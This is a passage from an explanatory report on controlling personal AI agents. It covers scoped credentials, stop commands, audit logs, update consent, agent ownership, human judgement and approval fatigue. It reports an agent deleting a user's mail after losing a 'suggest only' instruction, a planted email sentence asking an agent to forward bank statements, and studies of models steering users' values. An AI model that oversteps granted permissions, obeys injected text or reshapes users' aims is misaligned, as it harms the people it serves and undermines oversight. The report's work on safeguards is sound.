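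Payment companies have published their own schemes, several of which appear in *Provable Authority* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the person's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, so a mandate for a £180 flight should not pay for a different one. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol shows the merchant that the agent is genuine, but a genuine agent can still buy the wrong thing. NIST, the US standards agency, has also begun work on the subject with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

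### When a valid credential allows too much

Even a well-designed credential may be broader than the permission behind it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a general "send mail" credential. Because that credential is valid, the mail service would deliver any message from the agent to anyone.

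In slightly simplified notation, their condition for avoiding this is

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ *T*(*P*).

*P* is the policy that the person approved, and *T*(*P*) is the set of effects it permits. *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement the policy, and *E* gives all the effects they would allow. The function α describes those effects in the policy's terms, so that a particular request to a server becomes "summary sent to Bob". Sending the summary to Bob is on the left side of the condition but not the right, so the system fails. This is true even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition, like Pettit's definition of domination, is about what the agent could do.

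Checking credentials one at a time doesn't enforce limits that apply to a whole task. Suppose the household agent may buy one kettle and asks two other agents to look for it, each with permission to buy one. Both can stay within their limits and the person still receives two kettles. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. The agent checks the record and reserves the purchase in a single step, so two agents can't both claim it. Retries can also cause duplicate purchases. If a purchase times out and the agent tries again at the same shop, the shop can recognise the duplicate by its identifier, but the agent might instead try a different shop, which wouldn't recognise it.

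The choice of plan also affects how much access an agent needs. To find a booking reference, the household agent could ask for ten years of mail, or it could ask the person to forward one confirmation. The first plan may need every permission it requests, so removing unneeded permissions would not lead the agent to the second. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the access the plan requires and *G* is the access the person has already granted. It would ask for more access only if it found no such plan.

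### "Suggest only" as an instruction and as a credential

Yue wanted her agent to make suggestions without deleting anything, and Gmail can enforce that limit. The gmail.readonly permission only lets software view messages and settings. A broader one, gmail.modify, also lets it send mail and move it to the trash. Full access adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash, and Google tells developers to request it only if they need permanent deletion. The commands in Yue's screenshots came from the mail tool gogcli, which already had a read-only login option in January. Her agent was moving mail to the trash, so its credential must have allowed more than reading.

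The table compares the two ways of telling the household agent to "suggest only", assuming the agent can access the mailbox only through the read-only token.

| What goes wrong | Instruction in the chat | Read-only mail credential |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction drops the instruction and the agent starts deleting | No protection | The mail server rejects the deletion |
| The agent takes "that list looks good" as permission to delete | No protection | The mail server rejects the deletion |
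| A planted sentence in an email asks the agent to forward bank statements | Depends on the model | Blocks sending from this account, but not disclosure through another tool |
| An update makes the agent more eager to act | Depends on the model | The mail server rejects the deletion |
| The agent reads private messages it had no need to open | Little protection | No protection |
| The agent suggests deleting something important and the person agrees | No protection | No protection |

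The credential therefore prevents the failure that Yue described and several others that end in the same action. It does not prevent the agent from giving bad advice or reading mail unnecessarily. An agent that can also use a web browser could still paste the mail into a form, or delete it through a webmail page where the person is logged in.

The read-only credential also leaves the person to do the deleting, which is much of the work they wanted to hand over. One solution is to split the job. The agent reads the mail and proposes a list, the person ticks the items they agree with, and a small conventional program with a gmail.modify credential moves only those messages to the trash. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar scheme called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved. The agent never holds the stronger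 credential. The custodian also blocks unapproved sending, which gmail.modify permits along with trashing.

Two settings called "read-only" can give very different protection. Later versions of gogcli have a read-only option that the caller adds to each command. An agent that writes its own commands can leave the option out, so the option is closer to an instruction. A read-only login limits the credential itself, so the limit applies whichever commands the agent writes.

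Other rules need a checkpoint between the model and its tools. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers Progent, which checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy, and ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests that a browser sends. These can express rules that a mail server's permissions can't, such as "no purchases over £50 without asking". But a checkpoint controls only what passes through it, and it has to recognise the action. For example, to block purchases in a browser, ceLLMate has to identify which web requests make a purchase.

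### A stop that stops

According to Tom's Hardware, several commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked because OpenClaw's code looks for that message. Hers contained other words. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its stop phrases and began to accept punctuation after them, so before then its software had probably been passing at least those two messages to the model as ordinary conversation.

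OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as stop phrases, but the phrase still has to be the entire message. By default, anything else a person types while the agent is working goes to the model as guidance for its next step. "Stop" therefore passes the test above, but "please stop deleting my mail" apparently fails it. Nobody should have to remember that distinction in an emergency, and with a button they wouldn't have to. According to the same page, users who want to end a background process should ask the agent to kill it, which again depends on the model.

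Ending the agent's process prevents it from starting anything new on that machine, but doesn't necessarily stop other agents it has given work to. Revoking the credential has a broader effect, because services that check for revocation will then reject any new request made with it. Neither step cancels a request that a service has already accepted or recalls a sent email. Zhou and Zhang add the case of a purchase that times out, leaving nobody sure whether it went through. Revoking access prevents a retry, but the agent's records should list the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms whether it was.

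Ferreira requires every agent to have an identifiable owner with a shutdown power that nothing can bypass. The owner is whoever keeps the agent running, who may not be the person it serves. Yue ran OpenClaw herself, so she could reach the process. With a hosted agent, the provider is the owner, and the person may have only a "pause" button whose effect they can't check. Ferreira separately lets the person revoke the agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for them.

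The power to revoke the agent's access matters more for non-domination than the power to shut the agent down. If the person can cancel that access directly with their bank and mail service, the agent can do little to those accounts even if it is still running on the provider's servers. If the person needs the provider's help to cancel it, they depend on the provider's goodwill when they have most reason to doubt it.

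### A log the person can read and contest

People can't object to an agent's action if they never find out about it. Ferreira asks for a log of the agent's authority, evidence and decision in each consequential episode, along with the outcome. The log would also include decisions not to act, such as the household agent's choice not to mention an invitation it saw.

The scaffold and the outside services should write this log, because a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. OpenClaw's reply to Yue that she was right to be upset, for example, is poor evidence of what happened during compaction. Entries are also more useful if they distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would look at tracing each action to the agent's own identity and from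 there to the human who delegated it. That trail would be missing if the agent had used the person's password.

To contest a log entry, a person needs to be able to read it and needs someone who is obliged to respond. A log showing that the agent ignored a spending rule might support a refund, but only if the provider or the shop has a duty to consider the claim.

The log also creates a risk, because it may contain what the agent inferred about someone's health or marriage and when it decided not to mention it. Ferreira would therefore apply consent, data minimisation and retention limits to the log as well. A detailed log stored on the provider's servers gives the provider more knowledge of the person and potentially more power over them.

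### Updates the person can refuse

OpenClaw gives users a good deal of control over updates. The automatic updater that OpenClaw (2026) introduced in February is off unless the user turns it on, and a preview command shows what an update would do without installing it.

An upgrade can give an agent new powers that its user didn't choose. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent that someone talks to in one messaging app can now send messages through another by default. Users who never set this option get the new default when they upgrade, while those who explicitly forbade it keep their setting. Users who get the new default need to know exactly what the agent can now do that it couldn't before, and it would be safer if new powers started switched off.

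Tools can change in the same way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool might start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same, so an earlier approval would no longer cover what it does. In a system called ETDI, tool providers sign a numbered version of each tool's definition, including the permissions it needs, so that software can detect changes to the definition.

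People who refuse an update can miss security fixes. The OpenClaw release that expanded the stop phrases also contained 16 fixes labelled as security, one of which closed a gap that let hidden commands run behind misleading approval text. Someone who declined that release because they disliked another change would have kept the gap. Providers could reduce this problem by shipping security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. A company that hosts its agent can't run every old version forever, so for hosted agents a realistic right of refusal probably means advance notice, time to narrow or revoke the agent's access, and a way to leave.

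### Taking the agent's memory elsewhere

Switching agents would be easier if the person could take what the old agent had learned to the new one. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for governments to explore applying existing data-portability rules to agents from the start.

How an agent's memory is stored affects how easily a person can move it to another agent. OpenClaw keeps instructions and memories in text files that the user can open and edit, as Yue did before the incident. Another agent could read the same files. But in one of the designs Ferreira outlines, the agent would store what it learns about a person in small add-ons to the model's weights, which would probably be useless to a different model. An export of such an agent would need to include a written version of what it had learned, and some of that knowledge might be lost in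 writing it down.

### Agents owned by platforms or by their users

All these mechanisms limit what the agent can do to the person's accounts. But the provider still chooses the model, which requests it refuses, and which options it shows. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that the ownership of agents should change too.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between platform agents and agent advocates. A platform agent is controlled by a company that dominates search, shopping or communication, or hopes to, and is designed to serve that company's interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, and might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues see these as two ends of a spectrum and expect most agents to start near the platform end, because platforms already have the users, the data and large AI investments to recoup.

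Kapoor and colleagues' case against platform agents extends familiar complaints about platforms. Targeted advertising shifts average behaviour but has little effect on most individuals, whereas an agent would know its user "like a close friend" and could tailor its influence to them. People who let an agent do their shopping would also check less, which would make it easier for the company to favour its own products or those of sellers who pay. Training can stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and the company could use it to enforce any other rule it liked, whether or not users had reason to accept that rule. Kapoor and colleagues put part of the argument in republican terms, saying that two parties who depend on dealing with each other, and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, are subject to its arbitrary power.

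They propose three moves.

- **Public access to models and computing power.** An advocate built on a closed model depends on the strategy of the company that owns it, and even companies that release open models could change course. Kapoor and colleagues want public investment in capable models that no platform owns, and affordable computing on which to run them.
- **Open standards for interoperability and safety.** Agents would carry credentials identifying their main characteristics and someone accountable for them, and would use shared protocols to communicate. Independent clearinghouses would watch transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.
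- **Market regulation.** Platforms would naturally want to block agents that take users away from them. Regulators could forbid this, and perhaps require platforms to provide authorised agents with a direct software connection.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that a company selling advocates would face the same incentives as any other company and might later turn its product into a platform agent. Nobody has worked out how to guarantee an agent's loyalty to its user, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They argue that moving some way along the spectrum is still worthwhile. That seems right, but an advocate needs the same external controls as any other agent, because a company's promise to act only for its users also depends on goodwill.

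Security is a harder objection to answer. OpenClaw is fairly close to what Kapoor and colleagues describe, since anyone can inspect its code and run it at home. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) named it his pick for the software most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", because of the risk of prompt injection. It was then about two months old and hugely popular. People who run their own agent have to choose its permissions, install its patches and notice when something looks wrong. Even Yue, who works on AI alignment professionally, made what she called a "rookie mistake". By contrast, a large provider can employ security staff and fix a flaw for every customer at once.

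OpenClaw's record shows that running an agent yourself isn't enough to put its power under your control, particularly if the set-up guide recommends a broad credential. It doesn't show that self-run agents are less secure overall. The long public list of security fixes means that the software had flaws, but also that people were finding and repairing them, and a closed provider may never publish its list. Running the software herself didn't obviously cause Yue's accident either. A hosted agent with the same credential could have lost the same instruction, and she would have had no process to kill.

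Self-hosting an agent may also remove less of the provider's power than it appears to. OpenClaw can use models hosted by companies such as Google and Mistral, and those companies can still change how the agent behaves. Users can avoid this only by running an open-weight model on hardware they control, and they then take on all of the security work.

Many people might do better with a compromise in which a large provider runs the model and a custodian they choose holds the credentials and enforces the limits. Changing the model would then give the provider no new access to the person's email or payment card. The provider could still slant what the agent tells the person, because the custodian's limits cover only what the agent does with the person's accounts.

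## Preserving human judgement: what must stay with the person

Suppose the person forgot a close friend's fortieth birthday dinner. The household agent finds the friend's angry message, works out from the calendar what happened, and drafts an apology. The person thinks it sounds right and taps "approve". The friend writes back, still hurt. The agent drafts a warmer reply and suggests lunch. The person approves both, the agent books a table, and the friends make up.

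The person approved every step and could have stopped the agent at any time. Even so, many people would feel that something had gone wrong, and the friend might be upset to learn how the apology came about. The requirement about judgement is meant to explain why.

### Authorship, skill and aims

Judgement covers both forming one's own goals and weighing reasons. A designer who wants to preserve it might be trying to protect a person's authorship of their decisions, their skill in making them, or their standing to revise their goals.

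**Authorship.** A decision is a person's own to the extent that they settled it by weighing the reasons themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophical term "sourcehood" for the extent to which someone is the ultimate source of their own actions. When an agent drafts an apology and the person agrees to the wording, the agent has already decided that an apology was due, what it was for and how sorry to sound. If the person instead tells the agent "say I was wrapped up in work and it was selfish", they have made those decisions themselves and the agent only types the message.

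**Skill** is the ability to make the decision unaided. Delegating one apology barely weakens it, but a person who delegates every awkward message for five years may not know how to begin one.

**The right to change the goal.** The agent assumed that the goal was to repair the friendship. If the person had written the apology themselves, they might have noticed that they had been avoiding this friend for a year and didn't want the lunch. They were always entitled to change the goal, but nothing in the process prompted them to reconsider it.

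The power to stop an agent does not by itself protect a person's judgement. Stopping an action doesn't give them reasons, keep them in practice or make them reconsider what they want. People can also judge well with very little power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a prisoner may understand their situation and act on their own values within those limits. An agent could therefore meet the requirement of non-domination and fail to preserve judgement, or the reverse.

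### The case against delegating some decisions

The apology suggests an argument with three steps.

1. Some acts matter because of the judgement behind them. An apology tells the friend that the person has thought about what they did and minds about it.
2. If the agent does that thinking and the person only consents, the judgement is mostly not theirs.
3. Full delegation can therefore produce a well-written apology that lacks what makes an apology worth having.

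Decisions about one's own life, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, are hard to delegate for a different reason. Often there is no answer to look up until the person has worked out what they want. Sharma and colleagues say that people have to discover their values for themselves. They also warn that mistakes compound, because someone who acts on values that aren't their own ends up in circumstances shaped by those values and makes the next decision from there.

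People have always relied on lawyers and doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't a problem in itself. In their view, a doctor could still disempower a patient, because the doctor controls prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. Medicine manages this risk by training doctors in ethics and making patient autonomy a central principle. Personal agents have no comparable profession behind them. A lawyer or doctor also usually deals with one part of a person's life and leaves that person to decide whether to sue or have the operation, whereas a household agent handles the person's mail, money and contact with friends.

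These replies concern safeguards and breadth, so they would apply less to a narrow, well-regulated agent. They also don't explain what is wrong with the apology, since a human friend ghost-writing it would equally defeat its purpose. The argument therefore isn't specific to AI, although AI lets people have such messages written every day without needing a patient, articulate friend.

Another objection is that delegation frees attention for what matters, and for most errands it does. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, accept that depending on technology often reduces people's autonomy in one task while increasing it overall, and Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. But the objection doesn't apply when the delegated task is itself something people want free time for, such as thinking about a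 hurt friend.

The agent might also judge better than the person. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Insisting on a human contribution can therefore make results worse. The usual reply is that such experiments need a measurable standard of success, which a question like "should I apologise?" lacks. This is only partly convincing, because an agent might become better than the person at predicting what they will later regret. Someone who still wanted to decide for themselves would have to believe that doing so is worth some mistakes, and people will reasonably differ on how many.

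The argument supports leaving a fairly short list of tasks to the person. They should set and revise the goals, and should do their own thinking for acts whose value depends on it. Preserving their skills matters mainly when they need them for those two tasks or for noticing that the agent has gone wrong.

### What the agent's records can't settle

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. They use the term "anchor" for the point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system. Their main formal result concerns two situations that leave the same record inside the system, even though the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

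*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older adult who misses a dose of medication, although it uses the example for a different purpose. The person may have forgotten, or may have decided to stop taking the medication, and a reminder is the right response only if they forgot. Similarly, two people could have identical mailboxes and calendars even though only one of them wants the friend back.

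This result shows that something must come from outside the record, but not that a human must supply it each time. Li and colleagues agree that sensors, reference data and automatic checks can often supply it. Their claim that human judgement can't be eliminated depends on a further premise: if a system exists to serve people's purposes, some person or institution must be entitled to set and change those purposes. This premise is close to true by definition, since they consider only systems that serve human purposes, but for a personal agent it is hard to see an alternative.

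The difference between checking and authority matters more as agents improve. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep that figure at or above a target *τ*, the number of steps between checks can be at most

*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, Li and colleagues get 13 steps. A stricter target of 0.9 would allow only 2, while raising *p* to 0.99 and leaving the target at 0.5 would allow 68. A better agent therefore needs fewer checks. But no value of *p* entitles it to decide whether the friendship is worth saving.

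Li and colleagues add that a human sign-off means little unless the signer has the evidence, time and power to act on it. Without them, the signer is mostly there to take the blame. The person who approved the apology had the time and the power, but might not have reread the friend's message.

### When the agent changes what the person wants

An agent could do everything a person intends and still leave them with less control over their life. Researchers often define a safe AI as one whose behaviour matches what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) objects that this definition treats intentions as fixed, when the AI helps shape them. A system that recommends actions, learns from the responses and recommends again can gradually narrow the options a person considers. This can happen even if the system doesn't seek power, because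 people who want fewer and more predictable things are easier to satisfy.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who took recommendations from truthful, non-coercive systems aligned with their intentions. When a system could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The researchers conclude that developers should treat preserving agency as a separate goal, and suggest hard limits on a system's influence over values. They argue that even if nobody intends to lose their agency, protecting it shouldn't depend on what people intend, now or later, because the system can alter those intentions.

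The simulation shows that the effect follows from certain assumptions about influence, but it doesn't show that those assumptions hold for real people. The paper is also about superhuman AI and explicitly excludes the design of everyday language models. Its point about shifting intentions still applies to the household agent, but its claim about depletion is a prediction.

Experiments on real people have found smaller effects. Buijsman and colleagues describe one by Jakesch and others, in which participants used a writing assistant biased one way or the other to write about whether social media is good for society. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's position, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

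Buijsman and colleagues think that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise they can't ask whether it fits who they are. They consider such hidden changes worse than lost skills because lost skills are easier to notice and restore. The experiment measured opinions on one topic after a single session, so it doesn't show that anyone's deeper values changed or that the change in opinion lasted. A later section discusses whether such influence counts as manipulation.

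### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for loss of judgement in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential distortion.

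- **Reality distortion** is possible when the AI could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that their family is conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion** is possible when someone hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion** is possible when someone hands over actions that express their values, such as what to write to that partner.

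Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

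These rates measure the potential for distortion, since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, and found that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. In one group of about 50 cases, which closely resemble the apology, people sent partners, relatives and exes messages that the AI had drafted or coached, then came back with remarks like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of value judgement distortion, but they could detect only what people said within the same conversation.

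In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't really theirs. It stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer who trained an agent on immediate ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that this requirement is meant to prevent. In a test, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

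The users' ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The classifiers were imperfect, although over 95 per cent of the stronger model's classifications were within one level of a human's. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect changes in who used the product or who left ratings.

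A more basic limitation for personal agents is that the study covered a chatbot. Its users had to copy the message and send it themselves, which gave them a moment to reconsider. With the household agent, the user only has to tap. But most of the agent's errands look more like the study's technical conversations, where the rates were low.

### HumanAgencyBench

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 20 models from five developers on HumanAgencyBench, which has 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency. A language model grades each reply, starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults. In the table, a developer's name without a model name means the average for that developer's models.

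| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Results by model or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 66.9%; twelve models under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value that conflicts with, say, earning more money | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 50.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, xAI 34.3%, OpenAI 34.0%, Meta 25.9%, Google 22.2% |
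| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, xAI 21.4%, OpenAI 21.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 30.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Grok-3 both 48.3% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 21.0% |

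The results on important decisions are the most relevant to authorship. A typical model expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Scores could differ widely between models from the same developer, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5 per cent. The value manipulation test is the closest to measuring respect for a person's standing to revise their aims. It checks whether a model goes along with a strange goal or steers the user back to a conventional one. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on this test. Evidently, a developer can make a model reluctant to decide for people and still leave it inclined to correct what they want.

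The scores depend on contestable views about what supports agency. A person who has thought about a job offer for a month and asks the assistant to decide may find it patronising if it returns the question. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users, such as experienced ones who want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question, would prefer a lower-scoring assistant. They also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the grading model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while agreement between individual people was only 0.32. Agreement was weakest on what counts as encouraging learning.

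The 20 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also grades single replies to imaginary users, so it can't show whether a high-scoring model makes real people better at deciding.

### Does AI help cost people their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths, comparing colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any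 skill they lost was an established one.

The doctors may not have lost skill after using AI. The study wasn't randomised, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in sex and sedation, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI, and calls the result an early signal.

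A newer trial in Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of procedures before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after it, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they neither gained nor lost skill from it.

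This makes the Polish result look less secure but doesn't refute it. The trial counted polyps, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results were compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise.

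Losing a skill also isn't always a loss overall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may shift their attention from spotting polyps to examining the bowel more completely. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

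The evidence is somewhat stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. But participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be that those who asked were the ones who needed help.

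Results for programmers are more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. One explanation is that elite users still worked through problems themselves with AI's help, while the others had AI do the work for them. The data are observational, so they can't establish that AI caused either pattern.

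*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve the immediate result while leaving people's later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, though much depends on how the interaction is designed. The paper does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. None of these studies tested anything like handling a quarrel with a friend, and it is unclear whether that skill fades in the same way as the ability to spot polyps.

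### Designing for judgement

**Options with reasons.** The household agent could offer options instead of a finished apology: a short written apology, a phone call or waiting a few days, with a reason for and against each. The evidence from related systems is discouraging. Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining an AI's outputs haven't made people better at rejecting its wrong answers. Those techniques mostly explain predictions, so the finding is an imperfect guide to options in a personal decision. The agent would still choose which options to list.

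The agent may work better if it asks a question before it drafts anything, such as "What do you want her to know?" Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when they wrote it themselves. If that carries over to personal messages, the person should write the first version, however rough, and the agent should edit it.

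**Signals that advice may be failing.** A bad answer from an AI usually looks like a good one. Buijsman and colleagues therefore want systems to warn people when an input is unlike the training data, or when there is relevant evidence that the system can't take into account. They describe software that flags possible opioid addiction from a patient's purchases and may mistakenly count painkillers bought for a pet. The household agent could add a note to its draft: "You two spoke on Tuesday and I don't know what was said." Such a note is easy to add and shows the person where their own knowledge is needed. But Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet evidence that such warnings improve decisions, and AI systems can give confident wrong answers with no sign that anything is amiss.

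**Practice without the agent.** Pilots have to keep up their skills through regular training, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods for doctors. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results on whether such training works for people who use AI. They prefer to give the person and the AI separate jobs where possible. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and a flag from either sent the patient for further tests. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work, and the radiologist stayed in practice. At home, the person could write the difficult messages while the agent checks dates and facts and does tasks that few people need to practise, such as filing newsletters.

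Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, starts from the idea that a person has competing selves. He imagines a finance chief who tells an agent at midnight to "clear the queue" of 17 open decisions. The agent serves the exhausted self who wants to go home, perhaps at the expense of the self who would have questioned some of those decisions in the morning. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of his proposal, an Agent Charter would state which of the person's interests the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must refer back. Reflective Escrow would then hold a proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before the agent acts.

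The household agent's charter might allow it to move a dentist's appointment but forbid it to start a conversation about a personal relationship. That rule would have prohibited the unrequested apology. The escrow could have held the draft overnight with a note such as "I assumed that you want to stay close friends". This note would show the person the agent's assumed goal, whereas an ordinary approval prompt usually shows only the action.

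Schrage's proposal is theoretical. The same MIT summary mentions research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency, but that research didn't test the escrow. The delay would also be a nuisance for most errands and could do harm in some, since a friend waiting for an apology may take another day's silence as a refusal. A sensible charter would therefore reserve the escrow for a few kinds of decision, which the person would have to choose in advance, when they were not tired or trying to clear a queue.

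## Asking for approval in a way people can answer

An approval prompt is the usual way to keep a person in charge of an agent. The scaffold pauses a tool call, shows the person what the agent is about to do, and runs the call only if they agree. Because the scaffold is ordinary software, the prompt can work even when the model has lost or misread an instruction. But it protects the person only if they read it and can tell a good request from a bad one.

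Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. Their users probably see more approval prompts, and more technical ones, than the household agent's principal would, so the exact numbers may not apply to the household agent.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose the household agent asks for approval before every step of clearing an inbox, such as opening a message, filing a newsletter or deleting an expired voucher. The person says yes to the first forty requests. The forty-first looks the same, but it is to delete the school's message about a deadline. Approving without reading is the right choice nearly every time, so nothing corrects the habit until it causes a loss. Security researchers call this approval fatigue.

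Many approval prompts are hard to answer even for someone paying attention. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products show "Allow this action?" with no context, while others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

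Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands skip the prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

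An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many requests if 97 per cent of them were fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to show them one that they ought to refuse.

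### A test with one dangerous command

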